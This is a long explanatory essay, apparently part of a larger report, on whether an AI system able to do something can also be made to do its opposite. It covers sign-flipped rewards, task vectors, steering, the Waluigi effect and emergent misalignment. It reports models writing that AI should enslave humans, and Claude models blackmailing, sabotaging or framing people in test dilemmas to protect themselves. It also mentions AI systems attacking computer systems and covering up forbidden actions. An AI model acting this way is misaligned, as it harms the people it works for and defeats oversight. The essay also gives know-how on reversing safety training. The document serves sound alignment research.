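1. Before the model trains on each example, record how badly it predicts the correct answer, in bits. A confident correct prediction costs almost nothing, and a surprise costs a lot.
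2. After training, find the average cost per example on new examples from the same source.
3. Subtract that average from each recorded cost, and add up the differences.

Suppose a model's recorded losses on four training examples are 6, 2, 1 and 1 bits, and after training it averages 1 bit on new examples. Subtracting that average from each loss gives 5, 1, 0 and 0, so the model has absorbed 6 bits of useful information. Memorising random answers scores close to zero because it doesn't help with new examples. If a model that repairs software needs to absorb only a few bits before it can attack software, it must already have had most of what an attack requires, but if it needs many, the training probably taught it to attack.

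On the weakest reading of "can", a model can produce a behaviour if it could be trained from scratch to do so. Anwar and colleagues note that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can in principle approximate any continuous function when trained. Almost any model "can" therefore produce almost any behaviour and its opposite, given suitable data and enough computation. This makes the symmetry claim nearly always true but uninformative about the particular model, because a developer could equally well have started with a different one.

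### Why an evaluation needs a theory of capability

An evaluator who reports a score as a capability has already made assumptions about what a capability is. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, argue that evaluators should state those assumptions, as designers of tests for people often do. Most AI evaluations simply average the scores on all questions. This fits classical test theory, an approach from the early twentieth century in which

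observed score = true score + random error,

where the error averages zero and has nothing to do with the true score. A student who misreads one question may guess another correctly, so over a long test the errors roughly cancel out.

Jo and Wilson object that the errors of AI systems are often systematic. Scores shift with the phrasing of a question, the settings and the surrounding conversation, so Jo and Wilson add a separate term for each. Refusals are an especially clear example of systematic error. The invented model above would score about 1.4% on a test of 1,000 exploit requests and about the same on a test of 100,000, so the longer test would give a more precise estimate of its capability, but the estimate would still be wrong.

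Other theories give different results from the same answers. Item response theory accounts for how hard each question is and how well it separates strong test-takers from weak ones, so two AI systems with the same average score can receive different ability estimates. Cognitive diagnostic models break each task into the skills it involves. One version assumes that a test-taker needs all of those skills to succeed, except by a lucky guess, while another assumes that any one of them is enough.

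The version that requires every skill suits the symmetry claim well. A model that can find flaws and write fixes but cannot chain several flaws together will succeed at repairs and fail at any attack that needs a chain, even though the two tasks share a skill. Average scores for repair and attack would show that the model is worse at attacks, but not which skill is missing. The result depends on having the right list of skills, and there is no agreed list for complex tasks.

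Jo and Wilson do not claim that any one theory is correct. The formula above is also a theory of capability, and a cautious one. It defines a model's capability as its best performance, which makes sense for judging how much harm someone could do with the model. An employer choosing a model for routine work would find its average performance under ordinary conditions more useful.

### Hard cases

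A model that refuses every harmful request, whatever the prompt, lacks the harmful capability under Greenblatt and colleagues' definition, but has it under the Codex definition if light fine-tuning would bring it out. It may also have the capability under the simple conditional analysis, since it might well succeed if it tried, but this raises the same problem as the spider phobia case. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge the problem and suggest adding a condition borrowed from other philosophers, that a model has a capability only if some action that would lead to success is practically available to it. They measure availability by how likely the model is to produce text that counts as the action, so no such action is available to a model that is certain to refuse.

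By the formula, this model's capability is zero with prompting and perhaps high after a little training. Having both values is more useful than a single yes or no. A company can rely on the zero if it keeps the weights secure, allows no fine-tuning and is confident that no prompt works. It can't rely on the zero if it publishes the weights, because others could then train the model.

An external filter is different because it doesn't change the model. Harding and Sharadin imagine a perfect filter that blocks every harmful output. The model and filter together cannot deliver harmful outputs to the user, but the model keeps its ability to produce them, just as a glass stays fragile inside its packaging.

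A raw pretrained model, which has not been trained to follow instructions, raises the opposite problem because it has no settled aim that an evaluator could use. The Codex paper says such a model is better understood as "trying" to continue its prompt than as trying to be helpful. When asked a question, it may reply with more questions, because exam papers list one question after another. This is a failure to attempt the task, and worked examples in the prompt often fix it by making an answer the most likely continuation. Evaluators can also read the probabilities that the model assigns to different answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that a model unable to reply in the format that a false-belief test requires may still give the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one. A raw model's disposition depends so heavily on the preceding text that a single overall figure for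 it would mean very little.

The last case is a model that succeeds only because its prompt contains the answer. A model that translates French words using a dictionary in the prompt passes the simple test for trying to translate, because its answers change when the words change. A better check is to alter the dictionary. If the entry for *chien* is changed to "cat" and the model answers "cat", it is looking words up, which is a real ability but not the one in question.

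Whether such help should count depends on who else has it. A test whose prompt describes an unpublished flaw in detail overstates what most attackers could do with the model, because they would have to find the flaw first. If the vendor has published a fix that reveals where the flaw is, attackers have that information, and a test that withholds it will make the model look safer than it is.

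## Reversing a written-down goal and reversing a learned behaviour

An evaluator may know how well a system does something without knowing what would have to change for it to do the opposite. The change required depends largely on how the system stores its goal. In some systems, the goal is in a separate part that a programmer can read and edit. In a trained network, whatever serves as a goal is usually mixed in with everything else the network has learned.

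### An agent with a scoring function

An explicit-goal agent stores its goal as a separate, readable part that its planner uses. In the simplest design, a world model predicts the outcome of each possible action, a scoring function U gives each predicted outcome a number, and the planner searches for the action whose predicted outcome scores highest.

Suppose such an agent looks after 100 seedlings in a greenhouse on a freezing night, and U is the number still alive in the morning. A programmer then replaces U with −U.

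| Action | Predicted survivors | Score under U | Score under −U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn on the heater | 90 | 90 | −90 |
| Do nothing | 40 | 40 | −40 |
| Open the vents | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under U the agent turns on the heater, and under −U it opens the vents. The ranking of the three actions reverses, so the best plan becomes the worst. This also holds when the agent is unsure what will happen and compares average scores, because changing the sign of every score changes the sign of the average. The agent uses the same world model in both cases, including its knowledge that frost kills seedlings. As with Aristotle's doctor, this knowledge doesn't determine which result the agent produces.

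For an agent like this, the symmetry claim is nearly trivial, because both behaviours use the same knowledge and anyone who can edit U can obtain both. Equal skill is a further assumption, because the search must find the lowest-scoring plans as well as it finds the highest-scoring ones. A planner with three actions can check them all, but most planners have far too many and must choose which to examine. If the greenhouse planner only considers plans that resemble good gardening, it may never consider opening the vents, in which case the reversed agent will choose to do nothing.

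Sometimes the reversed search is a much harder problem. Navigation software can quickly find the shortest route between two towns. With its goal reversed, it would look for the longest route, which doesn't exist if routes can loop. If a route can't pass any junction twice, a longest one exists, but no known method finds it quickly on every large map.

The world model may also be less accurate about bad outcomes, for example if its data came mostly from well-run greenhouses. U also has to give different scores to different bad outcomes. If U gave 1 point when at least 80 seedlings survived and 0 otherwise, doing nothing and opening the vents would get the same score, and the reversed agent would have no reason to prefer opening the vents.

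### Two reversed goals

OpenAI reversed a goal by accident while training a language model to continue stories in a "positive and happy" way. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes the method. People read a passage with four possible continuations and picked the best. The researchers used these choices to train a reward model, a second network that predicts how much people will like a text. They then used reinforcement learning to train the language model to write texts with a high predicted reward, and penalized it for drifting too far from what it would originally have written.

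If training worked perfectly, the result would follow a simple formula:

new probability of a text ∝ original probability × e^(reward / β),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the original model is equally likely to write a happy continuation, with a reward of 1, and a grim one, with a reward of −1. If β is 1 and these are the only two options, the trained model writes the happy one about 88% of the time. With the sign of the reward reversed, it writes the grim one 88% of the time. Adding gibberish to the options would make little difference in either case, because its original probability is close to zero.

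While reorganising their code, the researchers introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. This would usually produce incoherent text, but the bug also flipped the sign of the penalty, so training still pulled the model towards natural language. The instructions had told people to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model quickly learned to write only that, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers describe the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output". They were asleep at the time and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

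The accident supports the claim that both behaviours are obtainable, but getting the second one required training the model. The goal was written down in the training program, not in the language model, so correcting the sign would have fixed the next training run without changing the model that had already learned from the wrong sign.

In 2022, researchers reversed part of a drug-design system's goal to warn others about misuse. The system generated molecules and scored them, with a penalty for predicted toxicity. The researchers changed that penalty to a reward. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational methods for designing cancer drugs, reports that the system then produced tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules in under six hours. Some were known chemical-warfare agents, and the system predicted that some of the new molecules would be more toxic than those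 agents.

Nobody made or tested the molecules, so, as the review points out, the demonstration shows how easily someone can redirect such a system and how much the search then finds, but not how toxic the new molecules are. The known agents among the results are some evidence that the search also worked for highly toxic molecules. A system that steers away from toxic molecules needs some way to identify them, so it already had much of the information it needed to search for them.

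### Keeping a design far from its reverse

If one wrong sign can do this much damage, a designer may want to avoid building any system whose reverse would be catastrophic. In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) proposes a limited version of this rule for artificial general intelligence. He argues that no small error should be able to turn a system's design into one that would produce an outcome worse than everyone dying quickly.

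Suppose that developers managed to write down human values exactly, as a function V, and built an AI to maximise it. Changing one sign would make the AI maximise −V instead, and so seek out the worst possible outcome by human standards. A cosmic ray hitting the hardware might be enough to flip the sign. Anyone who wanted to blackmail the AI could also use V to work out which threat would be most effective.

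One remedy is to give the AI a decoy, though Yudkowsky thinks the basic version would fail. The AI's scoring function becomes U = V + W, where W treats some harmless event as the worst thing that could happen. Yudkowsky's example is a piece of paper with a particular meaningless code written on it. If the sign flips, the AI fills the universe with such papers, which is no worse than other ways of destroying the world. He expects the AI to realise that the only reason anyone would have to produce these papers is that its scoring function penalises them, and so to leave W out of any successor it built. A variant uses an event that would have happened at least once anyway, which gives the AI a reason to keep W. The designers would then have to set the weight of W carefully, so that the AI spent only a little effort on preventing the event.

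Yudkowsky prefers not to write down all of human values, especially the parts that identify fates worse than death. An early AI could instead carry out limited tasks and avoid all large effects except those its operators had approved. If it learned from labelled examples, people could label both death and anything worse as "bad". An AI with its goal reversed would then have no reason to prefer the worse outcome. It could still produce one by accident, but Yudkowsky expects such outcomes to be a small share of the possible outcomes, so an AI is unlikely to reach one without aiming for it.

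Readers commenting on Arbital, a website that hosts the essay, raise two objections. The first is that an AI that cannot distinguish death from something worse will not care which it causes if it has to choose. This is a real drawback of the proposal, and whether it is acceptable depends on whether such choices are more likely than a reversed sign. The second objection is that values are comparative, so an AI can hardly learn what people want without also learning what they do not want. Using one label for all the worst outcomes partly answers this, but Yudkowsky concedes that the AI might still work out the missing distinctions.

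The proposal also offers little protection against ordinary catastrophes. Yudkowsky argues that any AI powerful enough to save the world is a small change away from one that could destroy it, much as a calculator that gives 34 for 17 + 17 is close to one that gives −34. The only way to avoid these catastrophes is to prevent the errors that cause them.

### Why a trained network has no single sign to flip

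A language model has no written-down goal for a programmer to edit. Training adjusts its weights together to improve its output, and nothing in the process puts knowledge in some weights and goals in others. Changing the sign of every weight would wreck the model's ability to use language along with whatever goals it has.

Reversing the model's output does not work either. If someone reversed the probabilities the model assigns to the next fragment of text after "The capital of France is", it would favour the fragment that had been least likely. That would almost certainly be an unrelated scrap of text rather than another city's name, because a believable false answer is much more probable than nonsense. A model that picks the least likely text will therefore never produce a convincing lie.

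A reward model is an exception, because its only output is a score, and changing the sign of that score reverses all its preferences. Further training can reverse them too, but this takes examples of the opposite preference. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a reward model on 1,000 pairs of answers from one subject area, labelled to favour the harmful answer. Its preferences also reversed in seven other areas, and more completely than those of the language model it was built from, when both had the same training. This may be because a model that outputs a single score can change in fewer ways than one that writes whole texts.

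### Subtracting what fine-tuning taught

The nearest thing to a sign change in a trained network is task arithmetic, which Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, introduced. Their method compares a model's weights before and after fine-tuning on some task. The differences, one for each weight, form a task vector:

task vector = fine-tuned weights − original weights.

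Adding the vector to the original weights gives the fine-tuned model, and subtracting it moves every weight the other way. If fine-tuning raised a weight from 0.50 to 0.62, subtraction lowers it from 0.50 to 0.38. Researchers can also multiply the vector by a number to make the change larger or smaller.

If subtracting a task vector reversed what the model had learned, a model with toxicity subtracted might become unusually kind. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI language model, on toxic online comments, calculated the task vector and subtracted it from the original model. An automatic classifier then judged the toxicity of 1,000 texts from each version. They also measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text.

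| Version of the model | Toxic texts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
| Toxic task vector subtracted | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Trained to predict toxic comments badly | 0.0% | more than 10 billion |

Subtraction removed most of the toxicity and barely affected the model's general ability. Training the model to predict toxic comments as badly as possible also removed the toxicity, but it destroyed the model's ability to write anything else. One would expect this, because nothing in the reversed training goal keeps the model's output close to natural language.

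The classifier measured only toxicity, so the figures don't show whether the edited model became kind or only stopped being toxic. There is good reason to expect the latter, because making insults less likely leaves the model with the other things it would have written, most of which are neither insults nor compliments. To get compliments, someone would have to ask for them or train the model on them.

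The same paper's image recognition results are more informative, because a network that avoided the right answers would score close to zero. Subtracting task vectors from the largest network tested lowered its average accuracy on eight target tasks from 64.8% to 19.0%, while its accuracy on a control task fell only from 75.5% to 72.9%. An average of 19% looks much more like a weakened ability than a reversed one, although one of the eight tasks could still have been reversed.

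Later experiments found that even removal is unreliable. Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing*, subtracted a toxicity task vector from a newer model, LLaMA-2-7B. The toxicity score fell from 51.4 to 17.3 on one test but only from 79.1 to 73.1 on another, and average performance on reasoning and knowledge tasks fell from 35.9 to 31.5. They attributed this to overlap between what the model had learned about toxicity and what it needed for other tasks. They then compared the toxicity vector with those of seven models trained on unrelated material, such as physics books, and subtracted only the part unique to toxicity. The two toxicity scores fell to 5.9 and 32.1, and the model kept most of its general performance. A plain task vector therefore contains much more than the behaviour researchers want to change.

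For robots, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile*, tested subtraction on a network that controls a simulated arm. They subtracted the task vector for each of ten skills in turn:

- Five skills almost disappeared, while the arm kept some of its other skills.
- Three skills survived, two of them completely.
- In the other two cases, the arm lost the target skill and every other skill as well.

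Even for the five successful subtractions, when the arm started from new positions, its other skills kept on average only 52% of their usual success rate. When Wang and colleagues removed a second skill after the first, the arm failed at all four skills they tested. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026) also warns that repeated subtraction gradually degrades language models.

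In one of the robot experiments, subtracting the task vector for opening a drawer reduced the arm's success at that task to zero. Adding the same vector to a model that already had the skill cut its success rate to 50%. The direction does matter, since a random change of the same size did much less damage than subtraction. But because both adding and subtracting the vector made the skill worse, this result is especially hard to reconcile with the idea that moving one way along a task vector produces a skill and moving the other way produces its opposite.

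The drawer skill was also easy to restore. After 250 steps of retraining, the edited network succeeded 85% of the time, while a network that had never learned the skill still never succeeded. This was one test on one skill, but it suggests that subtraction had mostly masked the ability. By the definition of capability used earlier, the edited network could no longer open the drawer without further training, but could still do so with a small amount of it.

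Personality is a better test of true reversal because a trait such as agreeableness has two ends. In *Personality Vector*, Sun, Baek and Kim (2025) could set a model's agreeableness anywhere from 1.1 to 4.9 on a five-point scale by adding task vectors at different strengths. But they lowered agreeableness with a vector from training on disagreeable conversations and raised it with another from training on agreeable ones, so this range is not evidence that subtracting a vector reverses a trait. Steering may come closer to a true reversal, since in *PERSONA* (2026) subtracting a direction for compassion from a model's internal activations made it less agreeable.

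### Goals that a model reads from its prompt

An agent built on a language model usually gets its goal from a prompt, so it is partly like the greenhouse agent and partly like any other trained network. Suppose an operator prompts an agent to keep a company's website online. Someone who can edit the prompt can reverse the goal, so that the agent tries to take the website offline, without changing the weights. Most of the agent's knowledge of servers is useful for either goal. The conspiracy experiment reversed its model's goal in the same way.

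A prompt can also avoid the conflict that comes from building two opposite habits into the same weights. *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) shows mathematically that if two tasks contradict each other, adding their task vectors cannot produce a model that does well on both, whatever strength is chosen for the second vector. A prompt changes the input instead, so one network can behave in opposite ways on different occasions.

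But rewriting a sentence is less exact than replacing U with −U. The reverse of "write an accurate summary" could be a summary with one subtle error, a wholly invented one or no summary at all, and the model has to guess which the operator wants. The change in behaviour can also be superficial. Sun and colleagues compared their task vectors with prompts that described the personality they wanted, such as "very" outgoing. When they set five traits at once, the prompts did better in an interview-style personality test, with an average correlation of 0.83 between the intended and measured traits, against 0.65 for the best method using task vectors. When the models wrote freely about themselves, the correlations fell to 0.29 for the prompts and 0.30 for the task vectors. The prompts had changed the models' answers about their personality much more than their style of writing.

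The new instruction also has to work against dispositions that come from training. The agent may refuse to take the website offline, just as the updated model in SecureBio's tests refused every request. Resistance can also arise without safety training. For example, Codex's habit of imitating buggy examples largely persisted when it was told to write correct code.

Safety training can therefore make a prompted goal easier to reverse in one direction than in the other. An operator could probably turn an agent that attacks websites into one that protects them just by rewriting its prompt, because the model is unlikely to refuse to protect a website. To turn a protective agent into an attacker, the operator might also have to disguise the purpose of the attack or retrain the model.

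## Whether training in a behaviour makes its opposite easier to bring out

In 2023 the writer Cleo Nardo argued that safety training, which developers use to make harmful behaviour harder to obtain, can make it easier to obtain. Nardo claimed that training a language model to have a desirable property makes it easier to get the model to show the exact opposite, and called this the Waluigi effect, after the villainous counterpart of the video game hero Luigi.

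Nardo's claim is stronger than the symmetry claim. If Nardo is right, training a chatbot to be polite makes it easier to bring out rudeness.

### The case for the Waluigi effect

Nardo treats a language model as something that continues a text by estimating what sort of character is speaking. Pretraining exposes the model to an enormous range of characters, and later training or a prompt makes some of them more likely than others. The argument then rests on three premises:

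- A rule implies its breach. If a forum displays a ban on some topic, its members have probably been raising that topic, so a model that reads the ban should expect to see more of it.
- Fiction is full of reversals. A villain in disguise talks exactly like a friend until the moment he is exposed, so friendly text never rules him out.
- The opposite of a trait is cheap to specify once the trait is. It takes a long description to define a particular character, but only a few more words to ask for the same character with the opposite loyalties.

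The last premise has a mathematical form. The cost of getting a character from a model, in bits, is

cost = −log₂(probability that the model plays that character).

Suppose a pretrained model would play a certain elaborate character one time in a million, and its opposite equally rarely. Specifying either one takes about 20 bits of information. If further training makes the first character the default, asking for its reverse might take only 3 bits, so the opposite seems to need 17 fewer bits than it did before.

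But the 3 bits don't include those needed to overcome the training that favours the original behaviour. If overcoming it takes another 10 bits, the total is 13 and training has made the opposite easier to obtain. If it takes another 30, the total is 33 and training has made it harder. Nardo's premises don't establish which figure is closer to the truth.

The premise that training in a behaviour makes its opposite easier to specify is also weak for simple traits. A pretrained model has already learned what both "kind" and "unkind" mean, so training it to be kind makes unkindness only slightly easier to specify. Training in an elaborate character would help more, but such characters often have no exact opposite. The opposite of a cautious financial adviser could be a reckless one, a swindler, or someone who refuses to talk about money.

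### Replies to it

One reply is that training doesn't reward the opposite. Suppose a model is polite in 90% of its replies and rude in the rest, politeness gets a reward of 1, rudeness gets 0, and β is 1. By the formula given earlier for OpenAI's story-writing model, training cuts the share of rude replies from 10% to about 4%. Real training is more complicated, and work on the subject has so far relied mostly on qualitative arguments. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) therefore introduces a way to measure which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning.

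This reply doesn't rule out the disguised villain, because a villain who behaves well throughout training earns the same reward as a hero. Nardo also conjectured that long conversations tend to end with the model playing the villain, since a polite character could still be a villain in disguise, but a single hostile remark shows that it is one.

In a simple model, each polite reply makes it less likely that a chatbot is playing a villain disguised as a friend. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it is playing a villain who is polite in 90% of his replies, and a 90% chance that it is playing a true friend, who is always polite. After 20 polite replies in a row, the chance that it is playing the villain falls to about 1.3%. However long the conversation goes on, the chance of ever seeing a rude reply cannot exceed the original 10%.

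Nardo's conjecture is more plausible if the model can only take the last ten replies into account. The villain's probability then never drops below about 3.7%, and the chance of at least one rude reply over 1,000 replies is roughly 98%. This matters less than it did, because current models can take in conversations far longer than ten replies.

In 2023, the main real-world evidence that training in a behaviour makes its opposite easier to bring out was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which turned hostile towards some users despite instructions to be pleasant. Poor fine-tuning may have caused this instead. ChatGPT was evidence against the claim, since further training seemed to make its opposite behaviour harder to bring out. General ability also confounds comparisons between models, because a more capable model is better at following all kinds of strange instructions. A fair test would train one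 copy of a pretrained model towards the property and another copy on neutral material, then measure how much prompting or further training each needs before it shows the opposite.

Even if training did make the opposite character more likely to appear, the model might not be good at what that character does. Models tend to portray villains less convincingly than heroes, for example. Nardo's claim is about how easily someone can bring a behaviour out, and it gives little indication of whether the model is equally skilled at the behaviour and its opposite.

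### Emergent misalignment

Training a model on a very narrow behaviour can change how it behaves in unrelated areas. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for coding help and the assistant writes code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned. For example, it wrote that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

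The control conditions help explain why. A model fine-tuned on secure code stayed well behaved, and so did one fine-tuned on the same insecure code in examples where the user had requested it for a computer security class. Flawed code alone was therefore not enough to cause the change. The change also depended on what the code implied about the assistant that wrote it, because an assistant that quietly sabotages its users is probably malicious in other ways too.

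The researchers also compared these models with one trained to comply with harmful requests. That model complied with such requests more often but gave far fewer misaligned answers to the open questions. So the effect, which they named emergent misalignment, is different from a loss of refusals. The later version, published in *Nature* in January 2026, reports misaligned answers in as many as 50% of cases.

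This is only weakly connected to the Waluigi effect, although in both cases a helpful assistant turns harmful. The researchers had trained the model towards bad behaviour, whereas Nardo's claim is about training towards good behaviour. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, found the same effect in models that had never had safety training, so training in good behaviour isn't needed to produce it.

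The OpenAI team looked for the cause inside the model using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activations into many features, each of which tends to be active in a recognisable kind of text. One feature, which they called a toxic persona, was especially active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Artificially increasing this feature made a normal model give misaligned answers, and suppressing it made a misaligned model give fewer of them. Fine-tuning the misaligned model on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore its normal behaviour.

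The most natural explanation is that the model already had the harmful character from pretraining and that fine-tuning only made it more prominent. Examples of insecure code contain nothing about enslaving people, so whatever the model wrote on that subject must have come from somewhere else. Shone and Dunlap (2026) provide further support in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. They compared individual neurons in models before and after fine-tuning, including some models that developed emergent misalignment, and concluded that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons acquired in pretraining.

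The change is also less uniform than a switch to the opposite behaviour would be. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) describe the resulting misalignment as broad but uneven across questions. They could partly predict which questions would get misaligned answers from the model's activations on those questions before the narrow fine-tuning, even when the activations came from the version that had only been pretrained. They also tried different learning schedules to see whether the model could learn the narrow task just as well without the broad misalignment, but found no strong example of this.

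This supports the symmetry claim by giving good evidence that modest further training can produce either a helpful or a harmful character from the same model. It doesn't show that the two characters are equally capable. A model that writes about enslaving humanity has shown a disposition to say such things, but it would need quite different abilities to do any of them.

### Steering towards a trait and away from it

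Suppressing and increasing the toxic persona feature are examples of steering, which changes a model's activations while it runs and leaves its weights alone. In its simplest form it works like this:

1. Collect contrasting examples, such as answers to the same questions written under an instruction to be malicious and under an instruction to be helpful.
2. Record the model's activations, at a chosen layer of the network, as it processes each set.
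3. Average the activations in each set, and subtract one average from the other. The difference is a direction that stands for the trait.
4. While the model writes a new answer, add a multiple of that direction to its activations to strengthen the trait, or subtract it to weaken the trait.

Real activations have thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. If the malicious answers average (3, 1) and the helpful ones (1, 1), the direction is the difference, (2, 0). If the model's activation in a new conversation is (2, 5), adding the direction gives (4, 5) and subtracting it gives (0, 5). The second number, which has nothing to do with malice in this example, stays the same.

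Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, automated the procedure so that it needs only a trait's name and description. They focused on evil, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and a tendency to make up facts, using two fairly small models whose weights are public. Adding a vector brought out the corresponding trait. When fine-tuning had strengthened a trait, subtracting its vector afterwards weakened the trait again, but also reduced the model's general ability to some extent.

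They also tried adding the vector, which pushes the model towards the unwanted trait, during fine-tuning and removing it afterwards. The model acquired less of the trait, contrary to what the Waluigi effect might lead one to expect. The vector had already moved the activations in the direction that fitted the training data, so training didn't have to change the weights as much.

Adding a vector and subtracting it don't change behaviour equally. An ordinary assistant already scores close to zero for evil, so subtracting the evil vector can barely lower the score, while adding it can raise the score across the whole scale. As in the toxicity experiments with task vectors, a score of zero doesn't mean the model is kind. Adding or subtracting too much of the vector also makes the text incoherent. Agreeableness would be a fairer test of whether the two directions are equally strong, provided the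 model started near the middle of the scale.

Steering has also become easier. In the part of the network that Shone and Dunlap studied, each neuron always adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the model's activations, so it works much like a ready-made steering direction. They selected neurons by looking at which texts activated them and what the neurons contributed to the output, without labelled examples or extra training. The selected neurons steered behaviour about as well as directions produced by training. Anyone with a model's weights can use this method to steer it towards a trait or away from it.

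### Control symmetry

*Control Symmetry*, Domenic Rosati's proposal for a 2024 research project, raises this as a concern about safety research. Rosati defines control symmetry as the degree to which a method for controlling an agent towards one end could equally be used to control it towards the opposite end. The main example is *Representation Engineering*, a 2023 paper led by the Center for AI Safety, which used steering to make a model less immoral and less inclined to seek power in a set of text-based games. The paper also used this technique to make the model more immoral and more inclined to seek power.

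A steering method might work equally well in both directions on a model that lacked the skill to do serious harm whichever way someone steered it. The method's symmetry therefore doesn't establish that a system able to produce a behaviour is also able to produce its opposite.

Rosati would like to find methods that can only make models safer, and suggests that one might exist for factuality. True statements are consistent with one another because they describe a single world. If someone pushed a model towards falsehood, contradictions would accumulate and might damage its general ability. Rosati offers retrieval, in which a model looks up documents before it answers, as a method that improves accuracy but doesn't help to make a model less accurate.

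This is plausible for a model that someone tries to make wrong about everything, but much less so for one that only needs to be wrong about one thing. In the conspiracy experiments, the model argued for false theories with invented evidence, and it only had to stay consistent for the length of a conversation. Retrieval is also easy to reverse, since whoever controls the documents can fill them with falsehoods.

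A sceptical reader of the proposal doubted that strongly asymmetric methods exist. The reader argued that if a system of any level of intelligence can have almost any goal, a method that teaches it to be nice to humans should work just as well for teaching it to be nice to man-eating tigers. The reader did allow for a mild asymmetry, because most people who write on the internet are moderately decent and psychopaths are fairly rare. A model trained on such text might need less further training to behave decently than to behave badly. But the experiments on emergent misalignment suggest that even making it behave badly can take little further training.

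### How widely good training carries over

If training towards a good property made its opposite easier to bring out, alignment training should sometimes backfire. The most detailed evidence comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which examines why earlier Claude models sometimes misbehaved in fictional dilemmas. In these tests, an AI agent can protect itself or pursue its assigned goal by blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option in 22% of cases on average.

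They first tried the obvious remedy, fine-tuning the model on thousands of similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaves well. They then varied what the examples contained. The amounts below are in tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes and generates.

| Further training | Amount | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
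| The same, with the assistant explaining its ethical reasons | 30 million | about 3% |
| More examples of that kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice examples are very different from the test, because the user faces the dilemma, the assistant only discusses it, and there are no tools to misuse. Yet training on them worked as well as 28 times as much training on cases that closely resembled the test. The result depended heavily on the quality of the advice. The rate of misbehaviour was 19% when the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why.

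In another experiment, training on texts about the constitution and on stories in which an AI behaves admirably reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. None of the stories was about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. The improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning.

Kutasov and colleagues think the bad behaviour came from gaps in Claude's safety training, which at the time consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. In an unfamiliar situation, the model seems to have responded to the test as if it were the opening of a dramatic story, and behaved like AI characters in fiction. In line with this, it misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

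Nardo was therefore probably right that fiction supplies models with harmful characters. But the model misbehaved less after reading stories about admirable AIs, whereas the Waluigi effect implies that these stories should also have strengthened the villains. In one experiment, the researchers placed an instruction to be ruthless before well-behaved answers during training, and misbehaviour fell further. This resembles adding the evil vector during fine-tuning.

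The dilemmas measure what a model tends to do when tempted, but Nardo's claim is also about what a determined user can get it to do. A model could blackmail nobody of its own accord and still be easy to talk into playing a blackmailer. The results are therefore strong evidence against the idea that good training backfires by itself, but only weak evidence against the idea that it makes the opposite behaviour easier for a user to bring out.

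Good results on one test also don't guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on test-like dilemmas didn't improve the model's scores on separate, broader audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. Models trained on the constitution still gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and when asked what they think.

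Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report more encouraging results in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents devise training methods against ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also reduced those failures on a benchmark the agents had not trained against, in audits with longer conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times as large. But these tests only covered failures that researchers already knew how to measure.

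Unwanted dispositions can carry over too, sometimes in ways that nobody can see in the data. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied fine-tuning a model on answers written by another model, its teacher. Removing the answers that showed a bad trait often did surprisingly little to keep the trait out of the trained model. For blackmail in the same kind of dilemma, they found small sets of prompts where dropping the examples made no difference, but having a different teacher answer the same prompts removed the behaviour. A developer can therefore train a model only on answers that look good and still pass on a disposition to do the opposite. In such a case the disposition comes from the teacher, so it doesn't need to be explained as a reversal of the good behaviour.

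By December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability researchers were less optimistic than the May results might suggest. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also refers to recent incidents in which Claude and other systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. This is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who found that some kinds of training spread well and others hardly at all, and who tested older models in a handful of situations. If a model's good behaviour covers only some contexts, a user looking for the opposite behaviour may only need to find one context outside them.

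## Experiments that test a behaviour and its opposite side by side

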